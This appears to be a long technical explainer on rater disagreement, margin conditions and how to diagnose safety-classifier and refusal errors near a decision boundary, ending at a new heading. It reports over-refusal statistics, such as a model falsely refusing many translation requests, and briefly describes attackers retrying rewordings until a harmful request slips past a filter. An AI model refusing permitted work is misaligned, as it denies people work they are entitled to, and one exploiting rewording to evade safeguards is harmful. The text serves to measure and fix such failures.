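A team can estimate its Bayes error before building a classifier. It has m raters label each case in a sample, finds the share who chose the less common label for each case (the minority share), and averages these shares. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, show that this estimate is too low on average, mostly because of borderline cases. With one rater per case, the minority share is always zero. With three, a case that would split raters evenly has an average minority share of 0.25 instead of 0.5, while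 a case that would split them 95/5 has one of 0.0475, almost the true 0.05. As m grows, the shortfall shrinks like 1/m for cases well away from an even split but only like 1/√m for cases near one.

For 10,000 images with around 50 labels each, Ushio and colleagues guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.00276, compared with 0.557 under an earlier bound. The estimate can still be badly off if raters work under different conditions from those behind the original labels. The raters for those images saw shrunken versions, which are harder to recognize, and the estimated lowest possible error rate was higher than the rate an existing model had already achieved. Safety raters who see a single message without the surrounding conversation could inflate the estimate in the same way.

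### How many raters a close call takes

Anyone who wants to know the majority label of a borderline case can ask more people, but the price rises steeply. The survey *Crowd Labeling* (2013) works out how often a majority vote is right. With 2L + 1 independent raters, each of whom gives the correct label with probability p, the vote is right with probability

q = Σ_{k=0}^{L} C(2L+1, k) · p^(2L+1−k) · (1 − p)^k

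Here k is the number of raters who get it wrong, and C(2L+1, k) is the number of ways to choose them. The "correct" label is the one that most of the whole pool of judges would give. For large groups, reaching q = 95% takes about 2.7 · p(1 − p)/(p − ½)² raters.

| Split among judges | Label margin | Raters for a 95% reliable majority |
|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 80/20 | 0.3 | 7 |
| 70/30 | 0.2 | about 15 |
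| 60/40 | 0.1 | about 65 |
| 55/45 | 0.05 | about 270 |
| 51/49 | 0.01 | about 6,800 |

If the label margin is ten times smaller, determining the label equally reliably takes about a hundred times as many raters. The perceptron's mistake bound also grows with the inverse square of the margin, but there the margin is a distance from the boundary.

When all errors count alike, money spent on labeling 51/49 cases is mostly wasted. Settling a thousand of them would take 6.8 million labels. Coin flips would decide about 500 of them wrongly, but each wrong decision adds only 0.02 expected errors, for a total of about ten.

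The table also assumes that raters err independently, but each rater brings the same habits to every item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined how many raters per item make a statistical comparison of systems reliable. When the simulation accounted for raters' behavior across items, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on DICES, a data set of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity data set.

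Finding out that a case is contested takes far fewer annotators than finding out which side has the majority. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that estimates of polarization among annotators improved little beyond 20 per item, though some variability remained however many there were. With 21 independent raters, the majority vote is right about 83% of the time on a 60/40 case but only about 54% of the time on a 51/49 case.

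### What a margin condition buys

How fast a learner approaches the best rule depends on how many cases have η near one half. Theorists have two standard ways to limit the number of such cases.

The stricter one bans close calls altogether. Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk bounds for statistical learning*, use the condition

|2η(x) − 1| ≥ h for every case x

which means that every label margin is at least h/2. With h = 0.2, for example, no case divides the judges more closely than 60/40. Let n be the number of labeled cases and V the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the learner's set of rules is (the largest number of cases that those rules can label in every possible way). Without the condition, the excess error of a learner that picks the rule with the fewest training errors is of order √(V/n). With it, the order falls to V/(nh), apart from a logarithmic factor. Halving the error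 then takes roughly twice as much data instead of four times as much.

For V = 100 and a million labeled cases, the first expression gives 1%. The second, with h = 0.2, gives 0.05% before multiplying by the logarithmic factor, which is about 7. Both figures leave out a constant. If h is below √(V/n), which is 0.01 here, the condition doesn't help because the learner has too little data to detect margins that small.

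The condition can hold even when judges disagree often. If every case splits the judges 75/25 one way or the other, the best rule errs a quarter of the time, yet h is 0.5 and the learner approaches that rule at the fast rate. Near-even splits slow learning more than the total amount of disagreement does.

In the example with divided judges, η passes smoothly through one half, so no positive h satisfies the Massart condition. The Tsybakov condition is more forgiving. It is one of the assumptions that *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) calls margin bounds, which require the probability of landing near the boundary to fall off in a particular way. In Audibert and Tsybakov's form it is

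P(0 < |η(x) − ½| ≤ t) ≤ C·t^α for every t > 0

The left side is the share of cases whose label margin is at most t but not zero. C is a constant, and the exponent α describes how quickly cases become rarer as the labels approach an even split. Making the band one tenth as wide lowers the upper bound on its share to a tenth of its original value when α = 1, and to a hundredth when α = 2. With α = 0 the condition does not restrict the share, and the Massart condition corresponds to an infinite α. In the example the share is 0.4t for any t below one half, so α = 1.

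This version doesn't count exact ties, but Kpotufe, Yuan and Zhao (2022) note in *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning* that other authors do. For a learner that takes labeled cases as they come, the best achievable rate is the same either way, because the excess-error identity gives a tie zero weight. Whether ties count matters only when the learner chooses which cases to have labeled.

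A related condition connects the label margin with ordinary distance. *An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary* (Locatelli, Carpentier and Kpotufe, 2017) assumes that at distance m from the boundary the label margin is at least c·m^(κ−1), for some constant c. If κ = 1, opinion jumps at the boundary. If κ = 2, it can change at a steady slope, as in the example. Larger values allow it to be nearly flat at the boundary, which makes the boundary hard to locate. When cases are spread evenly around the boundary, α is 1/(κ − 1), so κ = 4 gives an α of only one third.

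Audibert and Tsybakov study a classifier that estimates η from labeled data and blocks a case when the estimate is at least one half. They prove that its excess error is at most of order

n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d))

Here d is how many numbers describe each case, and β measures how smooth η is. Roughly, β = 1 means that η changes at most in proportion to the distance between two cases, and a larger β means that η curves more gently.

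The formula follows from the excess-error identity. With n labels, the estimate of η is typically off by about δ = n^(−β/(2β+d)). An error of that size can put a case on the wrong side only if its label margin is below δ, and the Tsybakov condition limits such cases to a share of C·δ^α. Each contributes at most 2δ, so multiplying by their share gives an excess error of about 2C·δ^(1+α). When α is higher, a given error in η can change the decision in fewer cases.

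With β = 1, d = 2 and all constants set to one, the rates are:

| α | Excess error falls as | Excess error with 10,000 labels | Labels needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n^(−1/4) | 10% | 100 million |
| ½ | n^(−3/8) | 3.2% | about 215,000 |
| 1 | n^(−1/2) | 1% | 10,000 |

Audibert and Tsybakov also prove that no other classifier can improve on these rates in the worst case. Their result requires that cases not be too sparse anywhere they occur. Without that requirement, the best rate for α = 1 slows to n^(−2/5), and reaching 1% takes 100,000 labels.

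A smooth η can't move away from one half abruptly, so when β is 1 or more and cases fill the region where η crosses one half, α can't exceed 1. An empty band between the classes removes this limit, and the excess error then shrinks exponentially with n. This explains the drop from 11 errors to almost none in the first example.

The formula requires far more labels when d is large. With d = 20 and α = 1, reaching 1% would take about 10²². Zhang, Shi and Zhou (2025), in *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, show that the rate doesn't depend on the total number of inputs if η is built up in stages, each from simple functions of a few inputs. Neural networks trained with the hinge loss then come within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rate. If each function is smooth with β = 1 and uses two inputs, the rate for α = 1 is again n^(−2/5).

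Zhang and colleagues consider even the strongest version of the Tsybakov condition reasonable in practice, because in many tasks, especially image classification, η is close to 0 or 1 for most inputs. Ushio and colleagues also find that real data sets often have well-separated classes. But people argue more about what a chatbot should refuse than about whether a photograph shows a cat, so a safety team should measure α on its own labels.

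The effect of majority voting also depends on α. According to *How many labelers do you have?* (2022), training on majority votes helps substantially when many cases are close to an even split. On easy data it can do harm, because the votes leave the classes almost perfectly separated, which makes logistic regression, a standard way to fit a boundary, unstable.

A single filter usually handles many subjects, some with a margin and some without. Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026), in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, analyze one predictor that has to do well on every group of cases at once. Its excess error falls as 1/n on groups that meet a margin condition and as 1/√n on the others, where n is the number of cases in the group. The learner doesn't need to be told in advance which groups meet the condition. Suppose it combines 1,000 candidate rules over 10 groups,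 and one group has 1,000 of the 100,000 labeled cases. Ignoring constants, the excess error on that group is about 0.9% with a margin and 10% without one.

Sun and colleagues prove that even when the best rule clearly outperforms the others on average across a group, every learner can still be limited to the slow rate. Their version requires a clear gap in each part of the group that overlaps differently with the other groups. A good average margin for "biology questions" could thus hide slow learning on biology questions that also belong to another group, such as medical questions.

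### When most errors lie elsewhere

How strongly errors cluster near the boundary depends on several conditions, and changing the numbers in the first example shows how much each one matters.

Cases near the boundary supply most errors only if enough cases fall there, but a small share can be enough. If the band within 0.1 holds only 1% of the cases instead of 20%, it still supplies about 20 of the 30 errors. If the system also gets a random 1% of decisions wrong for reasons unrelated to severity, such as garbled text, the total rises to about 129 errors, and the band supplies only 16% of them. A team would then prevent more errors by fixing the garbled text than by refining its boundary.

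Errors also spread out when judges disagree about cases far from the boundary. If the share of judges who call a case unacceptable equals its severity from 0 to 1, the best rule makes 2,500 errors and the learner makes 2,525. About 37% of the learner's errors fall in the band. Most of the rest occur at severities like 0.3, where the majority is clear but three judges in ten dissent.

A misplaced boundary is more dangerous. Suppose the learner blocks cases only when the estimate is above 0.8. It then makes about 3,000 errors, all missed harms, and two thirds of them are more than 0.1 from its own boundary, where it appears confident. A more precise estimate doesn't help, because the learner would then apply the wrong threshold more consistently. Massart and Nédélec's fast rate doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the learner can choose the best rule. If the policy is about intent, a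 learner that can respond only to alarming vocabulary can't choose that rule.

Their results, like Audibert and Tsybakov's, also assume that future cases come from the same source as the training data. On an unfamiliar kind of request, the learner's estimate may be much less precise. If the estimate's standard deviation is 0.5 instead of 0.05, the learner makes about 3,160 errors, and the fifth of cases nearest the boundary accounts for 29% of them, not much more than its 20% share of the traffic.

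More data may not fix this. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case with two regions. Labels in the first are coin flips, and a hidden rule determines labels in the second. If all the training examples come from the first region, even a billion of them won't help a learner find the rule, though a single label from the second would be enough. Young therefore distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty: real ambiguity, uncertainty that more of the same data removes, and uncertainty that only data from elsewhere removes. If the second region makes up a small share of the training data, the number of examples needed grows in inverse proportion to that share. For example, a kind of request that appears once in a million training cases will probably not appear in a set of 10,000.

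Attackers deliberately break the assumption. In the first example, a case at severity 0.65 has only a 0.13% chance of getting through, so random traffic produces few errors that far from the boundary. But if each rewording draws a fresh random error, someone who tries 1,000 rewordings of the same request has a 74% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who finds wording that reliably works can reuse it to cause errors at whatever distance from the boundary they choose.

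## Testing whether a system's errors lie near its boundary

The pattern in the last section came from invented cases whose true severity was known. In a real system the true severity isn't given, but the system's builders can still test for the pattern with labeled cases. The result helps identify the cause of the errors, and different causes need different repairs.

### The procedure

1. Draw test cases at random from the system's traffic. Have several raters who know the policy decide each case independently, keep every rater's answer, and treat the majority as correct.
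2. Run the system on each case and record its decision, its score and the signed distance, which is the score minus the threshold.
3. Sort the cases by signed distance and cut them into groups.
4. For each group, report the error rate and the share of all errors.
5. Sort the same cases again by how evenly the raters split, and report the same two figures.

With a flat boundary, a team doesn't need to divide the score by ‖w‖, because the division doesn't change the order of cases within one classifier. If the score is a probability p, the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), work better than p. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 look almost identical, but they correspond to odds of 99 to 1 and 999 to 1. For a chatbot with no visible score, a team can send the same request ten times and count the refusals. None of these measures is a true geometric distance when the boundary is curved, but they are usually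 good enough to rank cases.

Errors above the threshold are false refusals and errors below it are missed harms, so the sign of an error's distance from the threshold identifies which kind it is.

The share of test errors that fall close to the threshold depends on how the team picked its test cases. Suppose 2% of traffic falls close to the threshold, and the team tests 500 cases from there and 500 from everywhere else. It finds 100 errors among the close cases and 5 among the rest, so 95% of the test errors are close cases. In real traffic, close cases produce 0.02 × 20% = 0.4 errors per hundred requests and the rest produce 0.98 × 1% = 0.98, so close cases account for only 29% of the errors.

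Five errors in 500 also gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. The true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.3%, so the close cases' share of errors could range from 56% down to 15%. It therefore makes sense to spend more of the labeling budget on distant cases than their low error rate suggests.

If the threshold is well placed and both kinds of error count equally, about half the cases at the threshold are unacceptable, and the error rate falls with distance on both sides. If 90% of the cases just below the threshold are unacceptable, the threshold is too high.

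The AUC (area under the curve) helps distinguish a bad threshold from a bad score because it doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unacceptable case scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so it is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one.

Suppose the scores of each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and the AUC is 0.99. A threshold halfway between the classes then misclassifies 5% of each class. If every score drops by one standard deviation in another language, the AUC is still 0.99, but missed harms rise to 26% and false refusals fall to 0.4%. Lowering the threshold by the same amount brings both error rates back to 5%. With an AUC of 0.85, even the halfway threshold misclassifies 23% of each class.

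### Errors where raters disagree

In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) carried out the agreement half of this procedure on 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of the relevant dialect judged whether each comment was sexist, and they disagreed on 34% of them. Bazaid and Zubiaga then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and two smaller language models (encoders) that they had fine-tuned on part of the data.

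All three models did worse on comments where the raters had split. They differed from the majority, which counts as an error here, on 30–45% of the split comments and 9–23% of the unanimous ones. When raters split two to one, a rater picked at random differs from the majority a third of the time, so on those comments the models did about as well as a single rater or somewhat worse.

On the combined test set of 1,347 comments, GPT-5.6 Terra's results imply an error rate of about 34% on the split comments and 14% on the unanimous ones. The split comments made up 31% of the set and accounted for roughly half the errors. The other half were on comments where all three raters agreed, so disagreement among the raters doesn't explain them.

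GPT-5.6 Terra and the better encoder had similar overall scores (0.80 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect) but made quite different mistakes. In this table, the rows for unanimous comments cover the combined test set, and the other rows give the range across test sets.

| | Fine-tuned encoders | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors that were false alarms | 42–58% | 71–86% |
| Wrongly flagged when no rater saw sexism | 12–14% | 18–23% |
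| Missed when all three raters saw sexism | 20–22% | 7% |
| Group with the most errors | two of three raters said "sexist" (31–56% wrong) | one of three said "sexist" (51–59% wrong) |

The encoders made the two kinds of error about equally often, while GPT-5.6 Terra leaned heavily toward flagging.

One person sorted 245 of the errors by type of comment, so the categories depend on that person's judgment. Among the comments that GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged and both encoders got right, the largest category was religious advice about modesty, with 35 comments. All three raters had labeled 23 of those 35 not sexist.

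The encoders mostly missed sexism that contained no insult, such as a remark about a wife's duties or a generalization buried in a longer comment. GPT-5.6 Terra caught 73 sexist comments that both encoders missed, and all three raters had labeled 35 of them sexist. Some errors came from missing context. All the systems missed the same 14 sexist comments, six of which were sexist only in light of the video or the thread.

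A strong tendency to flag can hide the usual higher error rate on borderline cases. Bazaid and Zubiaga also tested four smaller models built for Arabic, which flagged 27–52% of the comments that no rater had found sexist. On the Egyptian comments, these models' error rate was about the same on split comments as on unanimous ones, or lower. The excess flagging had added so many errors on clear cases that the usual difference disappeared, which could mislead a team into concluding that borderline cases weren't the problem.

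These shares describe the test set rather than YouTube as a whole, because the sample included extra comments that a screening model had marked as sexist. Such comments made up 42% of the sample but only 17% of everything collected. When Bazaid and Zubiaga removed 90 test comments they had chosen as clear cases, the gap between split and unanimous comments changed by less than three percentage points.

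### Slips and real disagreement

Raters may split on a case because they disagree about it or because one of them made a mistake. Three raters are too few to tell which happened in any single case. If 90% of a large pool would call a comment sexist, three raters drawn from it will still split 27% of the time. If the pool is evenly divided, all three will agree 25% of the time.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examined the words that raters highlighted in HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers each labeled every post as hateful, offensive or normal and marked the words that justified the label. The study measured the overlap between two raters as the number of words both highlighted divided by the number at least one highlighted. On posts where the raters split between "hateful" and "offensive", the average overlap was 0.59 for pairs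 who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same label, a difference well within chance. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels.

Muhumuza and colleagues take this as a sign that raters read the same content but draw the line in different places. That is plausible, but a careless rater could produce the same overlap by highlighting the one slur in a post and then clicking the wrong label.

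Asking raters the same question twice gives a better test. Suppose raters differ only by chance, so that on any given case each has the same probability p of saying "unacceptable". One rater's two answers then differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and three raters split with probability 3p(1 − p). The share of cases on which three raters split should be 1.5 times the share on which a rater's two answers differ, even if p varies from case to case.

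In the Arabic study, raters contradicted their earlier answer on 6.6% of 96 repeated comments. Random inconsistency at that rate would split the raters on about 10% of comments, but they split on 34%, so most of the splits seem to reflect lasting differences between raters. Ninety-six comments is a small sample, though, and raters who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are.

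*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) studied slips by having annotators review their own work. Four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from the other in 500 pairs. Roughly 35% of labels on ambiguous pairs departed from the consensus, compared with 6% on the rest, a ninefold difference in odds. The comparison is partly circular because Chew and colleagues identified the ambiguous pairs from the annotations themselves, and labels depart from the consensus more often where annotators disagree.

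Two months later, the annotators reviewed their own labels and the reasons they had written for them. By this standard the result reversed, and the odds that annotators rejected their own label were about a third lower for ambiguous pairs than for the others. The annotators therefore still agreed with many of their labels that count as mistakes when compared with the majority.

A safety team can use the same method, although the original task had nothing to do with safety. The team can show raters their own minority labels again after a few weeks. If a rater withdraws the label, the team should correct its test set. If the rater stands by it, the case is contested, and the system's "error" may only be agreement with the minority.

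### Contested cases far from the boundary

HateXplain also shows why a team should sort its cases by rater agreement as well as by distance. Muhumuza and colleagues trained a BERT encoder on the majority labels. It classified 80% of the posts correctly where raters agreed and 58% where they disagreed. Raters disagreed on about half the test posts, and those posts accounted for about two thirds of the errors.

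On posts where raters split between "hateful" and "offensive", the model's average confidence in its wrong answers was 71%, even with three labels to choose from. Training on majority labels had led it to treat two-to-one splits as settled. A team that sorted these errors only by distance from the boundary could mistake many of them for confident errors on clear cases. But the study doesn't give the model's confidence when it was right, so we can't tell whether its errors were nearer the boundary than its correct decisions.

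Training the model with a separate output for each rater reduced its average confidence in those wrong answers to 50% but did not improve its accuracy on split posts, which fell from 58% to 55%.

Teams should also measure agreement on the decision that their system makes. In 43% of the test posts that split the raters, they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or merely offensive. For a filter that blocks both, either label leads to the same decision.

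### Flagged but not refused

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) measured distances from a boundary directly. It tested three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, on prompts translated into 23 languages. On average, the models refused 88% of harmful prompts in the ten languages most common on the web, but only 44% in six much rarer ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba).

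Aziz and colleagues tested whether the models make these errors because they can't tell harmful prompts from harmless ones in the rarer languages. They computed a harmfulness score from each model's internal activations, using examples from the ten common languages only. The score still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones in the rarer languages, with an AUC above 0.85 in most cases. But harmful prompts scored lower than they did in the common languages, so a threshold set on the common languages was often in the wrong place. One or two labeled examples of each kind in the new language were often enough to improve the threshold.

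Aziz and colleagues then built a classifier on these activations, calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in each rare language, and pushed the model toward refusal whenever the classifier flagged a prompt. Refusals of harmful prompts rose from 44% to 67%, and refusals of harmless ones from 10% to 13%. The table gives the average distance from the classifier's threshold for each outcome. The three models' scores have different scales, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

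| Model | Harmful, newly refused | Harmful, still not refused | Harmless, still answered | Harmless, newly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.460 | 0.324 | 0.526 | 0.342 |
| Gemma | 0.551 | 0.276 | 1.120 | 0.353 |
| Llama | 0.394 | 0.319 | 0.703 | 0.419 |

In all three models, the failures were on average closer to the threshold than the successes. The harmful prompts Gemma still missed were half as far from it as the prompts the method had corrected, and its new false refusals were less than a third as far away as the harmless prompts it still answered. These averages don't show what share of the errors fell within any given distance.

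They are also unsigned, so they mix prompts on opposite sides of the threshold. The classifier had correctly flagged 67.8% of the harmful prompts that Qwen failed to refuse (869 of 1,281), 50.3% of Llama's (898 of 1,786) and 6.3% of Gemma's (20 of 315). Nearly all of Gemma's failures were classifier errors, typically by a small distance, so a better threshold might catch many of them. It would not help with the two thirds of Qwen's failures that were already on the correct side. In Amharic, the classifier flagged 84% of the harmful prompts, but Qwen refused only 32%.

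Aziz and colleagues describe such cases as failures to act on a harmfulness signal that is already present. A correct flag shows that an added classifier can find information about harm in the activations, but not that the model uses this information to choose its reply. Some of these failures may also be harmless in practice, because the automatic judge counted garbled replies as non-refusals, and small models often write poorly in rare languages. But when people checked 600 of the judge's verdicts, most of the mistakes were answers counted as refusals.

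This kind of failure can occur only when one component computes the score and another decides what to do. It can happen in a model that has to produce its own refusal or an oversight system whose alerts nobody acts on, but not in a content classifier that automatically blocks a reply when the score crosses the threshold.

### Different boundaries for different tasks

The procedure so far assumes that one boundary applies to every request. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* gives a reason to doubt this for false refusals. The study placed sensitive text in various ordinary tasks and recorded how often Llama-3.1-8B refused. The model falsely refused 37% of translation requests and 24% of requests for keywords, but under 2% of requests to label parts of speech.

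The model's activations formed a cluster for each task. Falsely refused requests lay within their own task's cluster, close to requests the model had answered, and didn't gather in one region with the harmful requests it had correctly refused. The direction from answered to falsely refused requests also varied by task. In Llama, the best single direction accounted for 80% of the pattern in correct refusals but only 47% in false ones.

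The contrast was much weaker in the other two models, at 79% against 75% for Qwen2.5-7B and 74% against 67% for Gemma-3-4B. Some samples were also small, and the translation figure was based on only 49 prompts. The evidence for separate boundaries is therefore fairly good for one model but tentative in general.

When tasks have different boundaries, pooling them makes errors look farther from the boundary than they are. Suppose a model starts refusing translations at a score of 0.3 and sentiment questions at 0.7, and a team measures every distance from 0.5. A falsely refused translation at 0.35 is only 0.05 past its own boundary, but it appears to be 0.15 from the pooled one, on the side where the model should have answered. Running the procedure separately for each task and language avoids this, if each has enough test cases.

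### Reading the results

It makes sense to look at rater agreement first, because contested labels distort every other figure. The team can then set aside the cases where raters disagree and examine distance, AUC and the kind of error on the rest.

Some errors may fit none of the diagnoses below. The request in code words from the first section was clearly unacceptable, yet it lay far on the "allow" side of the learner's boundary. A few errors like that will barely lower the AUC, and no reasonable threshold would catch them. Fixing them requires training examples of a kind the learner hasn't seen.

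A system can also have several of these problems at once, as Llama did in the rarer languages.

| Diagnosis | Sign in the test results | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | Most errors are of one kind. The AUC is high, and a different threshold removes most of the errors on fresh cases. | Reset the threshold with labeled cases from the affected language or task. |
| Weak separation | Both kinds of error occur around the threshold, even where raters agree. The AUC is low, and no threshold helps much. | Retrain with more examples from near the line, or give the classifier more context, such as the whole conversation. |
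| Contested label | Errors gather where raters split, at any distance from the threshold. Raters stand by their labels when they see them again. | Settle the question in the written policy, or report these cases separately. More labels of the same kind won't settle it. |
| Recognition without action | The score is on the "refuse" side of the threshold, but the model answers anyway. | Train the model's response, or let the classifier block the reply itself. Moving the threshold won't help. |

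## Finding borderline cases in advance

The tests in the last section need labeled cases, and labeling takes time and money. A team would rather identify the requests likely to cause trouble before anyone labels them and before the system fails on them. Several signals that a program can compute for unlabeled cases give some warning. Each signal is a number, and it is useful if it tends to be higher for borderline cases than for ordinary ones.

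Some signals identify cases with a small margin, where the learner may err, and others identify cases with a small label margin, where people disagree. AUC can measure how well either kind of signal separates borderline cases from ordinary ones, instead of unacceptable cases from acceptable ones.

### The model's own score

The signal that takes the least computation is how close the model's score is to its threshold. If the model gives a probability p that a case is unacceptable, and the threshold is one half, its uncertainty is 1 − |2p − 1|. This equals 1 when p is one half and 0 when p is 0 or 1.

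A team can take such probabilities at face value only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of its decisions are right when it is 80% confident. To measure how far a model falls short, one sorts cases into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

expected calibration error = Σ_b (n_b/n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b and n is the total.

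*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured this for content moderation. The benchmark takes about 200 items from each of seven public safety data sets, half harmful and half benign. Each model answers (A) to flag an item or (B) to let it pass, and its confidence is the probability it gives to the letter it chose. Hu's main test covered six older open models. The last column of the table is calculated from the published error rates.

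| Model | Error rate | Calibration error | Errors in the less confident half of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 14% | 0.126 | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17% | 0.168 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 0.195 | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 26% | 0.197 | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32% | 0.127 | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 0.368 | 64% |

All six models were overconfident. A standard correction, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds by a constant T chosen using labeled cases. For Gemma, the best T was about 6, which turns a confidence of 99% into 68%. Temperature scaling cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 across the six models.

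Temperature scaling doesn't help a team find borderline cases, because dividing every log-odds by the same number leaves the cases in the same order of confidence. OLMo had one of the lowest calibration errors in the table but the worst ordering. The less confident half of its cases contained only 62% of its errors, compared with the 50% that a random half would contain on average.

Calibration on a balanced benchmark also doesn't carry over to real traffic. Suppose a calibrated model gives an item an 80% probability of being harmful on a benchmark where half the items are harmful. If only 1% of real requests are harmful, and harmful and harmless requests each otherwise resemble those in the benchmark, the probability that the same item is harmful is about 4%.

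Newer models may be better calibrated. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) asked 14 recent models for the probability that a comment was toxic. Their calibration errors ranged from 0.05 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.19 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The test used only 56 comments, so small differences between models mean little.

A model's own score can be a poor guide to where people disagree. Yadav's main experiment used 142,658 online comments, each with a known share of raters who found it toxic, and tried to identify the quarter that split raters most evenly. Ranking the comments by the uncertainty of a cheap commercial model, anonymized as System One, gave an AUC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance. When the model put the probability that a comment was toxic at 97%, on average only 49% of raters found it toxic, so some of the comments the model was surest about were among the most contested.

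Models trained on the same collection of comments did much better than System One. On a subset of 435 comments, the uncertainty of Google's Perspective classifier had an AUC of 0.75 and that of a version of the open classifier Detoxify had an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.56 for System One. A model's score can thus reflect a small label margin if the model was trained on raters' judgments of similar material.

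### Disagreement among models

Disagreement among several models is another sign that a case may be borderline. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Thirteen language models and three doctoral students classified all of them under the same written instructions. In the seven studies where the students agreed most, they still disagreed on 135 of 700 texts.

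The results for those seven studies imply that two different models, picked at random, disagree on about 8% of the texts where the students agreed and 27% of the texts where they split. Flagging every text on which such a pair disagrees would mark about 83 texts, including 37 of the 135 that split the students. Disagreement between models therefore helps identify contested texts, but a single pair misses nearly three quarters of them.

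Disagreement among the models also predicted disagreement among subject experts. In two of the studies, Nakamura and colleagues asked experts to classify the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. Pairs of experts gave the same answer 93% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second.

Flagging every case on which two models disagree produces many flags on safety data. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of model annotators gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of the samples in BeaverTails, a set of prompts and replies. At that rate, one pair would flag 10,000 to 20,000 cases in a dataset of 100,000.

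Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, tried to get more information from a panel by comparing its members' reasons as well as their votes. They gave five copies of GPT-5.4 Nano different priorities: preventing harm, cultural context, community norms, free expression and the law. Each copy decided whether to keep or remove a post and explained why. A program then measured how similar the five explanations were.

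The method sorts posts into four groups by whether at least four of the five copies agreed and whether their explanations were similar. Wawer and Chudziak expected posts to be most contested when the copies gave similar reasons but reached different decisions. They tested this on 1,000 posts from a hate-speech corpus, trying to identify the quarter of posts on which human raters disagreed most.

The F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are contested) and recall (the share of contested posts that are flagged) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Flagging every post would give an F1 score of 0.40.

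| Signal | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One copy's stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Agreement among ten answers from one copy | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Split in the five votes | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Variety of meanings in ten answers | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Dissimilarity of the five explanations | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Four-group sorting | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Classifier trained on 200 labeled posts | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The four-group method beat every signal that needed no training and roughly matched the trained classifier. The lead is modest, and Wawer and Chudziak did not repeat the runs to see how much the scores vary by chance. When five identical prompts replaced the different priorities, F1 fell to 0.50 and the advantage disappeared.

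The 127 posts with similar reasons and different decisions had the highest average disagreement among human raters, 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. But fewer than four out of five panel members agreed on 762 of the 1,000 posts. Since only about 250 posts counted as contested, a team that flagged all 762 would be right at most a third of the time.

Splitting a question into parts can also turn a single model into a kind of panel. Yadav asked System One about six aspects of toxicity, such as insult, threat and obscenity, and averaged its uncertainty over the six answers. This raised the AUC for contested comments from 0.46 to 0.75, although the model's plain score still better predicted serious errors. The AUC was only 0.52 with three other questions, on sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targets a person, and also with the original six on a hate-speech corpus. The method works only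 when the questions match what people disagree about, which a team may not know in advance.

### Instability under rewording

A small change in wording can move a request across a nearby boundary. One can therefore reword a case, or the instructions, several times without changing the meaning and count how often the decision flips.

Nakamura and colleagues gave seven open models 64 versions of each set of instructions. Six models' answers varied more on texts the students had disagreed about. With GPT-OSS-20B, for example, two versions gave different answers about 4–6% of the time on texts where the students agreed and 17–18% where they disagreed. Mistral 7B, the oldest model, varied slightly less on the texts where they disagreed.

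A model's decisions can flip for reasons unrelated to the case. When Hu swapped the letters assigned to "flag" and "do not flag", OLMo went from missing 80% of immoral actions to missing 2%, while its false alarms on acceptable actions rose from 3% to 73%, because it was choosing partly by letter. A team should therefore also measure how often decisions flip on clear cases, and treat only a flip rate above that baseline as a warning that a case is borderline.

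Asking a model the same question repeatedly is a weaker test for borderline cases. Over ten runs, GPT-OSS-20B changed its answer at least once on 41% of the texts the students disagreed on and 11% of the others. Gemma 3 27B did so on only 2% and 1%, too rarely to be useful. On Hu's benchmark, agreement among repeated answers was worse at ranking errors than the probability of the chosen letter for all six models.

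### Neighbors with opposite labels

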